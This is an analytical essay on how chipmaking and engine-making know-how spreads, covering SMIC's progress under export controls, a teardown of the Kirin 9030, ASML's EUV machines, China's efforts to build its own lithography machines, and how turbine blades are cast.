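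SMIC had been working on 14 nm for years by then, for a time with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research institute imec. The Chinese press often repeats the claim that the yield of SMIC's trial wafers rose from 3 to 95 per cent within 300 days of Liang's arrival. SMIC has confirmed neither figure. The 95 per cent may describe a simple test chip. It is hard to believe as the yield of a saleable processor, because regular production did not start until late 2019.

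Volumes were still tiny in the first quarter of 2020, when 14 nm chips made up 1.3 per cent of SMIC's revenue, or about $12 million, according to HQEW's *中芯国际Q1净利大涨423% 14nm工艺贡献1.3%营收*. SMIC planned to expand from 4,000 wafers a month in March to 15,000 in December. Huawei, its most important early customer, moved a mid-range phone chip to SMIC from TSMC's 12 nm process, although SMIC's technology was not yet as good.

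Liang resigned in December 2020 with a letter that Zafar reproduces in translation. He wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that an average company would take over ten. His count was generous, since it included 12 nm, a refinement of 14 nm, and an intermediate process called N+1. He was also angry that SMIC had not consulted him before deciding to make Chiang, his old superior at TSMC and lately of HSMC, its vice-chairman. Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reported that SMIC's shares fell almost 10 per cent when the letter became public. Liang later withdrew his resignation, and Chiang left after 11 months, according to the South China Morning Post.

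SMIC took about four years to get from 28 nm to 14 nm, and Liang was there for only the last two. Under him, it went from 14 nm to a first version of 7 nm in two or three years. This is probably the best evidence in SMIC's history that experienced people can carry know-how from one company to another. But SMIC also had new factories, more state money and Huawei as an eager customer in the same years, which could also have sped up its progress. The 200 engineers may have mattered as much as Liang did.

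### The lag before and after export controls

The United States imposed its first serious controls on SMIC in December 2020, when it put the company on a trade blacklist, and made them much broader in October 2022. Before the blacklisting, SMIC could buy most of the tools it needed, although the Dutch government had already stopped ASML from delivering an EUV lithography machine that SMIC had ordered in 2018. The table shows roughly when each company began regular production. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* gives the same years for 7 nm.

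| Period | Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 28 nm | Late 2011 | Second half of 2015 | About 4 years |
| Before the controls | 16/14 nm | Mid-2015 | Late 2019 | About 4½ years |
| After the controls | 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |
| After the controls | Density of TSMC's 6 nm (N6) | Late 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| After the controls | 5 nm | Spring 2020 | None by December 2026 | Over 6½ years so far |
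| After the controls | 2 nm | Late 2025 | None by December 2026 | Not yet known |

The 7 nm date is the least certain. The first SMIC chip of this class that outsiders identified was a bitcoin miner, which the analysis firm TechInsights examined in 2022. A miner is an easy first product because it is a small chip that repeats one simple circuit. TechPowerUp's *SMIC 7nm-class N+1 Foundry Node Going Live by Q4-2020* describes the yield as not great but gives no figures. Huawei's Kirin 9000S, a full phone processor made with SMIC's improved N+2 process, went on sale in 2023, which would make the lag five years. But Liang's letter described N+1 as already in mass production in 2020, which would make the lag less than three years.

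SMIC was about four years behind when it could still buy most of its tools. If it had stayed four to four and a half years behind, it would have had a 5 nm process in 2024. By December 2026 it still had none, so export controls may account for over two years of the lag at 5 nm, and their share is growing.

This estimate is based on only two generations. If SMIC was speeding up under Liang, it might have reached 5 nm even earlier without the controls, which would then account for more of the delay. But Western governments were already limiting some exports to China in the earlier period, under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The lag at 7 nm hardly grew after 2020 because TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use EUV. SMIC could follow the same route with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which it could still buy for several years.

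SMIC's four-year delay is also much longer than those of Intel and Samsung, which had the same tools but far more money and experience. Tacit know-how surely explains some of SMIC's delay, but its smaller budget and the shortage of customers for its most advanced chips might also explain some of it.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

The best public evidence on SMIC's latest process, N+3, comes from a teardown of a phone chip made with it, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro. In June 2026 the STEEL Team and colleagues, who run a teardown laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis, sliced through the chip's processor cores and on-chip memory and measured the slices under an electron microscope. They cut in two directions, across the transistor fins and across the gates, because each cut exposes different layers of wiring. For comparison, they did the same with the Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that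 TSMC makes with its 6 nm process, N6.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Height of a fin relative to its width | 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Spacing of gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest metal lines | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Patterning of those lines | Quadruple | Double |
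| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A standard cell is a small, predesigned circuit that chip designers use as a building block, so shorter cells fit more transistors into the same area. The density figures were calculated from the sizes of two common cells rather than by counting the transistors on the chip. The measurements come from a handful of slices, and the laboratory treats the smallest dimensions as approximate. They still show that SMIC matched the density of TSMC's N6 without EUV, which TSMC uses for several of N6's layers.

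SMIC got there with a more laborious process. DUV machines can print lines about 80 nm apart. To halve the spacing, a factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. This double patterning reduces the spacing to about 40 nm, and SMIC had to repeat the process to reach 32.5 nm. Any error in the thickness of either film changes the width of the final lines, and the widths of the Kirin's metal lines alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nm. SMIC also saved space by placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC didn't need to do in N6.

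The 32.5 nm figure attracted attention because the corresponding lines in Intel's newest laptop processors are 36 nm apart. But these lines only connect transistors inside a cell. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that Intel's 18A process is still denser and far more energy-efficient than N+3. SemiAnalysis estimates that N+3 has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

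TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had identified the process six months earlier. It described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, with significantly larger features than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) was more favourable, describing performance "approaching 5nm-class technology". Both descriptions fit the measurements, since N+3 has about 82 per cent of the density that SemiAnalysis gives for TSMC's 5 nm process, which places it between 7 nm and 5 nm. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis compete to sell teardowns and would gain from exposing each other's mistakes, so their agreement on this point is more convincing.

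### How much of the power gap is due to the process

The phone chip is much further behind than its density suggests. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small efficiency cores draws 1 watt and does 20 per cent more work on whole-number calculations. Huawei's core therefore needs over five times as much energy for the same job. The comparison is a little unfair, because any core wastes energy at top speed. But according to the STEEL Team, the Kirin's overall performance only matches that of Android flagship phones from three years earlier, and its energy efficiency is even further behind.

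SMIC is responsible for only part of this, since Huawei designed the cores. A core's speed is the work it does per clock tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. The first depends mostly on design and the second more on the manufacturing process, although each affects the other. The fast core in Apple's M1 chip of 2020, which TSMC made at 5 nm, draws about 4.5 watts, as Huawei's does. It is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's and does 35 per cent more work per tick, which implies a clock speed about 16 per cent higher. By this rough calculation, work per tick accounts for about two-thirds of the speed gap between the two cores.

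That probably overstates the role of design. A denser process lets designers put more transistors into each core, and Apple used them to do more work per tick. With Apple's newest chip, the M5, work per tick accounts for just under half of a much larger gap. Comparing one core design made with both processes would be a cleaner test, but no outsider has been able to do this.

The improvement over Huawei's previous chip, the Kirin 9020, is easier to divide between SMIC's manufacturing and Huawei's design. Both chips have almost the same area, and the medium-sized cores shrank by about 22 per cent with little change in design, so most of the shrinkage was SMIC's work. The same cores do 17 per cent more work per clock cycle, which the STEEL Team credit to Huawei, but they use 7 per cent more energy for each integer calculation. Huawei's engineers are evidently good at making up for a weaker manufacturing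 process, so a user who looks only at the phone's speed may credit SMIC with Huawei's work.

### Yield, cost and capacity in 2026

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows its yield at 7 nm. The company has stopped publishing the figures that would show how its advanced processes are doing, as DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, has complained. What remains is a set of estimates from banks and the press, mostly for N+2:

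- Morgan Stanley put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip at 30 per cent in 2025 and expected 70 per cent by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.
- An analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho also arrived at about 30 per cent, as reported by Saleem, in *Mizuho: Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units*.
- Bloomberg reported roughly 20 per cent for the largest chips of another Chinese designer, Cambricon, a figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

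These sources may have talked to the same people. Rumours are even less reliable. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster* repeats one anonymous claim, then reports a second leaker's opinion that the first leaker made it up.

The bank estimates can at least be checked against the size of the chips. Huawei's 910C combines two 910B dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. If 30 per cent of these dies work, yield formulas for random and for clustered defects imply that SMIC's process has 0.18 to 0.25 defects per square centimetre, at least twice the 0.09 that TSMC's 7 nm process reached. At that density, 73 to 78 per cent of chips the size of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip, would work. This would explain how Huawei can sell phones in large numbers while its AI chips remain scarce.

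By this calculation, Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70 per cent yield in 2027 looks optimistic, because such a large die would need a defect density of about 0.055, well below TSMC's 0.09. Spare circuits could make up some of the difference, but in that case SMIC's present defect density is also worse than the calculation suggests. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses smaller dies of about 400 mm², probably to improve yield, as Epoch AI suggests. At the same defect density, the smaller die would raise the yield from 30 per cent to a little under half. Huawei also depends on SMIC much more than before, since many of the older 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC.

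N+3 is newer and more complicated, so its yield on large chips may well be lower. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that it will be too low for data-centre AI chips, even though the process works for phones. N+3 had been in products for only four months at the time, and SMIC will have learned something since.

Capacity estimates are also uncertain. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. Even the 2026 figure is well below the estimate for TSMC's capacity at 2 nm alone. Huawei's own complaints are better evidence that supply is tight. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said in September 2026 that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that phone chips had to share it with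 Ascend, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Fifteen chipmakers are seeking SMIC's 7 nm capacity, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026).

SMIC's accounts give little indication of what a 7 nm chip costs to make. Eastland (2026), in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, calculates that in the first half of 2026 SMIC earned about $2,174 per 300 mm wafer or equivalent, against TSMC's $8,940. Most of that difference is because SMIC's business is mainly in older processes. Its gross margin was 30 per cent in the third quarter, less than half of TSMC's. Depreciation made up 42 per cent of its costs over the first three quarters, so new factories reduce its profits regardless of their yields.

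SMIC regularly produces 7 nm chips, but nobody can say whether this production is competitive, because its main 7 nm customers cannot freely choose their foundry.

### A lead that held, and a follower that kept going

Both sides of the argument about export controls can find support in SMIC's record. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese foundries have full factories and good profits in older processes but still lag in lithography, precise measurement and the most advanced chips. By the time SMIC matched the density of TSMC's N6 process in late 2025, TSMC was already making 5 nm and 3 nm chips and starting on 2 nm. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes a Chinese industry analyst who thinks the gap "is no longer wide", but the article, which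 appeared in the state-run Global Times, gives no measurements to support him. Still, SMIC reached 7 nm under sanctions and then developed a 6 nm-class process with the same kind of machine, which is more than many people expected in 2020.

Some of the progress since then has come from packaging rather than better transistors. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, unveiled in September 2026, stacks two layers of circuitry. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the main layer is made on SMIC's N+3 process and the other on the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Stacking shortens the wires and fits more transistors in the same footprint, but it also uses more wafers per chip, and Huawei is short of wafers. It does not improve the manufacturing process itself, so even if a stacked chip matches the density of a TSMC generation,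 that is little evidence of how far SMIC lags behind.

The STEEL Team think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process in its next generation without EUV. It would have to use quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect this to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. If SMIC reached that density in 2028, it would be eight years behind TSMC at 5 nm.

The know-how is also spreading inside China. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, and the STEEL Team say the government told it to. A state can thus make one of its companies share its secrets with another, which no court or market would do. The time Hua Hong takes to match SMIC's yields will be a good measure of how much of a process can be handed over when the owner has to cooperate.

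The controls have also given SMIC customers for an imperfect process, which Samsung has struggled to find. Huawei cannot go back to TSMC, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes the Chinese AI market as captive. SMIC's factories ran at 97 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Making more advanced wafers gives its engineers more defects to study, but without an EUV machine they will still have to pattern the same layer four times.

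## Lithography machines: know-how built into equipment

Only ASML makes the EUV machine that SMIC lacks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use it, but none of them could build one. Collins noted that a skill can become routine when a manufacturer builds it into a machine that anyone can switch on, and a lithography machine does this for thousands of skills. A chipmaker that buys one for roughly $200 million benefits from decades of German mirror-making without learning to make the mirrors itself. A government can also withhold all of these skills from a chipmaker by blocking the sale.

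EUV machines, however, need continuing support from ASML after they are installed. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' factories. Each trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised. One prevented a breakdown after feeling a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Buyers in effect keep paying for some of ASML's know-how for as long as the machine runs, so an embargo can still hurt them after delivery.

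### From a drop of tin to a printed wafer

The best DUV machines print with light that has a wavelength of 193 nm, and immersion models sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, but almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. ASML therefore had to enclose the light's whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Materials were also hard to choose, because many give off gases in a vacuum that can dirty the mirrors.

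To make the light, a generator sends 50,000 droplets of molten tin into the vacuum chamber every second, and each has to arrive at the right place at the right moment. This part of the machine comes from Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013.

A laser from the German company Trumpf then hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the much stronger second pulse turns it into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off the EUV light. The two hard parts are getting enough light and keeping tin debris off the mirror that collects the light. Cymer's engineers struggled for years to reach 250 watts, the power needed to expose 125 wafers an hour, as Hofman (2022) recounts in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML.

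The machine needs so much power because its mirrors lose most of the light. Even an excellent EUV mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of it, so after a dozen reflections little more than 1 per cent is left (0.7 to the power of 12). The mirrors come from Zeiss, another German company, and take months to make. Gilli and colleagues write that if one were enlarged to the area of Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre.

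Partway along its path, the light bounces off the mask, a patterned mirror that carries one layer of the circuit at four times its final size. Two or three companies, among them Hoya and AGC, make blanks with few enough defects for these masks, and the Japanese company Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the instruments that inspect them with EUV light. The mask moves back and forth during exposure, accelerating at a rate that would take a car to 100 km/h in a fraction of a second.

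Below it, a table called the wafer stage has to carry the wafer at exactly a quarter of the mask's speed and line up each new layer with the earlier ones. This is ASML's own speciality. Its machines have had two tables since the early 2000s, so they can measure one wafer while printing another. The wafer's light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, comes mostly from a few Japanese companies, which have to adjust its chemistry to the machine.

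ASML's most important skill is making all of this work together. Heat from the laser and vibration from the mask must not disturb parts whose tolerances are often smaller than an atom. The machine has over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, and ASML refines many of the specifications jointly with those suppliers. Gilli and colleagues call this integration "closer to art than to codified science". No single engineer knows how to do it, and stolen drawings would leave out most of the reasons behind the dimensions.

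### Thirteen years from first shipment to first product

ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and joined a consortium of American chipmakers and national laboratories two years later. In August 2006 it announced that it had shipped two demonstration machines, one to a university in Albany, New York, and one to IMEC, a research institute in Belgium (ASML 2006). The Albany machine printed the first full-field test chips in 2008. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

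ASML had expected to get there much sooner. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, once predicted volume production by 2006. In a roadmap shown at a conference, ASML (2009) gave the demonstration machine's speed as 5 wafers an hour and promised 60 in 2010 and 125 by about 2012. A pre-production machine reached Samsung in 2010, but its light source was far weaker than planned. ASML did not ship the first model for high-volume production until 2017.

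Chipmakers had to take part in this work because many of the problems only appeared in a factory. A light source that runs well for an afternoon may clog with tin after a month. A new photoresist can change how much light the wafer needs, which changes the demands on the source. Chip designers also need new software to use the finer patterns. Benschop told Hofman that even after the machine's launch, chipmakers needed one or two process generations to learn to use it fully.

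TSMC and ASML worked so closely that the head of TSMC's EUV development called them "one team", according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). Their target was 500 wafers a day for a month. A machine running at 125 wafers an hour could expose six times as many in a day, so reliability was a bigger problem than speed at that stage. They redesigned the droplet generator to make droplets about half the size, which produced as much EUV light but left less tin on the collector mirror, so the mirror lasted longer.

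The customers also paid for the development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 per cent of ASML between them and agreed to fund its research. By some estimates, the industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV by 2014, before anyone had sold a chip made with it.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that had once dominated lithography, never produced a commercial EUV machine. Works in Progress attributes this to their secrecy, which left them to solve every problem alone and bear all the risk. But the American consortium had also shut them out because it feared Japanese competition, and ASML had already won most of the customers. Long experience in lithography was not enough to succeed in EUV, but this case doesn't show whether Nikon and Canon failed for lack of know-how or lack of partners.

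### What the export controls cover

The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China in 2018, and the Dutch blocked SMIC's order in 2019. After the broad American controls of October 2022, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, in September 2023. On 7 September 2024 it extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing as well as further sales.

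These controls left a large gap. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and some Chinese factories can still buy the 1980i, which can make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published any evidence. Gilli and colleagues argue that even a complete machine would help China less than many people fear. Engineers could take it apart, learn how ASML arranged its parts and improve their own components. They would still have to learn how to tune thousands of parts to one another, find suppliers for the photoresist and masks, and keep the machine running without ASML's engineers.

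### China's EUV prototype and light source

China has built a prototype EUV machine, but it hasn't made a working chip. A team in Shenzhen completed the prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

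Former ASML engineers built it, some of them recently retired and working under false names. Reuters' sources thought the project would have been nearly impossible without them. The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera at each desk films the work. The filming looks like an attempt to capture know-how that the workers might not think to write down.

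The prototype is weakest in its optics, which fits Gilli and colleagues' claim that know-how is spread over many companies. ASML's former employees could bring their knowledge of ASML's work, but Zeiss makes the mirrors. The case is still good evidence that hiring can help a follower advance, since the recruits got a machine to produce light in a few years.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The company lists an output above 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). ASML needed 250 watts. If speed rose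 in proportion to power, 15 watts would process seven or eight wafers an hour, close to the speed of ASML's 2006 demonstration machine.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. A light source is also only one part of the machine. Some Chinese researchers hope to avoid tin by generating EUV light with a particle accelerator, but that work is at an even earlier stage.

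### Chinese immersion DUV machines

China's progress on the older technology is more concrete. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Two days later, Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, via The Straits Times, 2026). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and Hua Hong.

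Aishengna was founded only in August 2023, but it took over teams from two older efforts. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on DUV lithography since 2002, and Yuliangsheng is a start-up linked to Huawei whose prototype SMIC was reportedly testing in 2025. The first five machines are for 28 nm chips and had entered trials in chip factories by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

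Materials are another weakness. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, as James (2026) notes in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A factory that used a Chinese machine with Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to an embargo.

### Does the July news refute the AI Futures forecast?

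Five weeks before the news broke, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They predicted that China would have immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. At first glance, the DUV forecast was wrong by almost a decade.

But Low and his co-authors were forecasting when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use, with one milestone for DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and another for EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm and below. For each date, they took a comparable starting point in China and added the time that ASML or the whole industry had needed.

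| Milestone | Starting point in China | Comparable point elsewhere | Years from there to the goal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV at 7 nm | SMEE's founding, 2002 | First DUV research machine, 1988 | 30 | 2032 |
| DUV at 7 nm | SMEE's first early-type DUV machine, 2011 | ASML's first such machine, 1991 | 27 | 2038 |
| DUV at 7 nm | Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 | 2033–2036 |
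| EUV at 5 nm | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | American EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Start of serious development, 2021 | American EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | ASML's demonstration machines, 2006–2008 | 12 to 14 | 2037–2039 |

The progress described in the July report falls short of the DUV milestone in several ways. Aishengna's machines are for 28 nm. They use the same 193 nm light as a machine that can make 7 nm chips, but multi-patterning at 7 nm requires successive exposures to line up far more precisely. The milestone is also about factories producing chips with the machines, and Aishengna has only started producing the machines. Five machines a year is also far fewer than the 130 James gives for ASML. Even the 20 planned for 2027 would be less than half of China's average yearly imports of DUV machines between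 2021 and 2024. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly wrote that "a handful of immersion DUV tools" did not amount to tools for high-volume manufacturing.

The forecasters had also accounted for most of the news. They knew about Yuliangsheng's prototype and its target of mass production as early as 2027, and they expected the resulting machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. If Aishengna has matched that machine in 2026, the same method gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. In September 2026 an analyst at the bank UBS made a less generous comparison, judging China's lithography to be at a similar stage to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Starting from the 2004 comparison, the method gives 2037 to 2040.

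So the July news does not refute the forecast, but the result depends heavily on which ASML machine is chosen as comparable. The early end of the third row also doesn't fit the forecasters' definition. Their eight years end in 2015, when ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm, but TSMC didn't begin selling 7 nm chips until 2018.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that China will take as long as ASML did. ASML took from 2007 to 2018 to reach 7 nm, but for much of that time its customers were still making chips at 28 nm or above and had no use for a 7 nm machine. SMIC wants one now, and it already knows how to make 7 nm chips with ASML's machines. Chinese engineers can also skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon, which it abandoned for tin. Low and his co-authors discuss several of these advantages, along with state money, espionage and help from AI,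 but leave them out of the calculation.

SMEE's record points the other way. It built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since, so its progress has been much slower than ASML's. Chipmakers avoided its equipment as long as they could buy better, so they couldn't help it find the faults. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls have weakened this obstacle by giving SMIC a reason to accept inferior machines. Low and his co-authors name adoption by chipmakers as one of the most valuable signs to watch, so Aishengna's deliveries are evidence for a date near the early end of their range.

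The EUV forecast is harder to check because ASML is the only company that has ever commercialized EUV. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that with a single example, "never" is also possible. But the estimates fit the Shenzhen team's own expectations. If the prototype makes its first working chips in 2030, it will be roughly where the Albany machine was in 2008, and ASML needed another 11 years after that to reach its first commercial products. At that pace, China would have commercial EUV in 2041. China might well be faster, but a date before 2030 would require it to do in three years what took ASML more than a decade.

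### How much of the chip gap is due to the machines

Judging by SMIC's lag before the export controls, being denied tools accounts for about a third of its delay at 5 nm so far. If SMIC had to wait until 2038 for a Chinese EUV machine, 18 years after TSMC's first 5 nm chips, that share would rise to about three-quarters. However, SMIC may reach similar density sooner with DUV.

Even SMIC's progress at 7 nm depended heavily on foreign machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML DUV machines that the country had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. Without those machines, SMIC would probably have lagged by much more than four years at 7 nm.

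An embargo on a machine only works for long if the other side cannot learn to build it. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC now mass-produce world-class etching and deposition machines, so a ban on foreign ones hurts China much less than it used to. The embargo on lithography machines still works because the know-how to build them is harder to assemble. Tacit know-how also explains much of the tool gap, but it belongs to ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf and their suppliers, and TSMC uses it by buying machines.

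If the embargo ended, SMIC could buy that know-how too, and it would get a mature machine instead of the unreliable one that TSMC had to help improve. It would still have to reduce defects in its own factories, as Samsung and Intel have had to do with the same machines.

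## How turbofan engines are made, and how their makers learn what fails

A chipmaker usually learns within a few months whether a process change has worked, but an engine maker may have to wait years because some faults appear only after thousands of hours in flight. The engine maker must first cast parts that survive in gas hotter than their melting point. It therefore needs experience from both the foundry and aircraft in service, and the in-service experience takes much longer to collect.

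### Why engines run hot

In a turbofan, most of the air from the fan flows around the core and out the back. The rest enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it, a combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, which drives the compressor and the fan. The fan saves fuel by moving a lot of air and speeding it up only a little. An engine that moves twice as much air but speeds it up by half as much gets the same thrust and leaves half as much energy in the moving air.

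Engineers call the sequence in the core the Brayton cycle. Angel and Basak (2020), in *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades*, give its ideal efficiency in terms of two temperatures, that of the gas entering the turbine (Ti) and that of the exhaust (Te). In an ideal engine their ratio depends only on r, the factor by which the compressor raises the pressure:

η = 1 − Te/Ti = 1 − r^(−(γ − 1)/γ)

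Here γ (gamma) is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. A pressure ratio of 10 gives an ideal efficiency of 48 per cent. A ratio of 50, about what the newest large engines reach, gives 67 per cent.

The temperature of the gas drops out of the final formula. In a perfect engine, hotter gas would produce more power from each kilogram of air but would not improve efficiency. Real compressors and turbines have losses, however, and hotter gas makes those losses smaller relative to the useful work. Suppose both are 90 per cent efficient and the pressure ratio is 50. With gas entering the turbine at 1,500 K, the core turns about 45 per cent of the fuel's heat into work. At 1,900 K it turns about 52 per cent into work and gets nearly twice as much from each kilogram of air, so a smaller core can drive the same fan. (Angel and Basak repeat a rule of thumb that every extra 10 °C adds 1 per cent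 to efficiency, which looks too generous by this calculation.)

### From wax to turbine blade

The high-pressure turbine blades sit directly behind the combustor. In a large Rolls-Royce engine, each weighs about 300 grams and spins at over 12,000 revolutions per minute in gas at around 1,700 °C, according to The Engineer's *Jewel in the crown*. The centrifugal force on each blade equals the weight of a double-decker bus. Air from the compressor, already heated to more than 600 °C by compression, flows through channels inside the blade and cools the metal to about 1,150 °C.

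Makers use nickel alloys because they stay strong up to about 85 per cent of their melting point, whereas steel and titanium weaken rapidly at about half of theirs. Much of the alloys' strength comes from gamma-prime, an ordered compound of nickel and aluminium that forms particles about half a micrometre across. The recipes are surprisingly public. Angel and Basak list the compositions of twenty turbine-blade alloys, some to hundredths of a per cent. The list leaves out limits for impurities such as sulphur, a few parts per million of which can loosen the oxide layer that protects the metal.

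Elements that help one kind of blade can harm another. Pratt & Whitney made its first single-crystal blades, which have no internal crystal boundaries, from ordinary alloys that contained carbon, boron and zirconium to strengthen those boundaries. In the new blades, the three elements had no boundaries to strengthen and formed carbides that made the blades more prone to fatigue (Langston, 2018, *Single-Crystal Turbine Blades Earn ASME Milestone Status*). By the early 1970s, alloys without them were available. A later Pratt & Whitney alloy needed 3 per cent rhenium, a metal so scarce that the company signed a long-term contract with a Chilean mining firm to secure its supply.

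A foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the blade's cooling channels. It injects wax around the core to form the outside of the blade and pushes in platinum pins to hold the core in place. It then repeatedly dips the wax in ceramic slurry to build up a shell, and melts out the wax. These steps and materials are all published, but foundries generally don't disclose how far a particular core shifts or shell shrinks during casting, which determines whether the blade's thin walls come out at the right thickness. Some of this knowledge belongs to suppliers. Rolls-Royce's foundry in Derby buys its cores from specialists such as Ross Ceramics, according to Foundry Trade Journal's *Flying High*.

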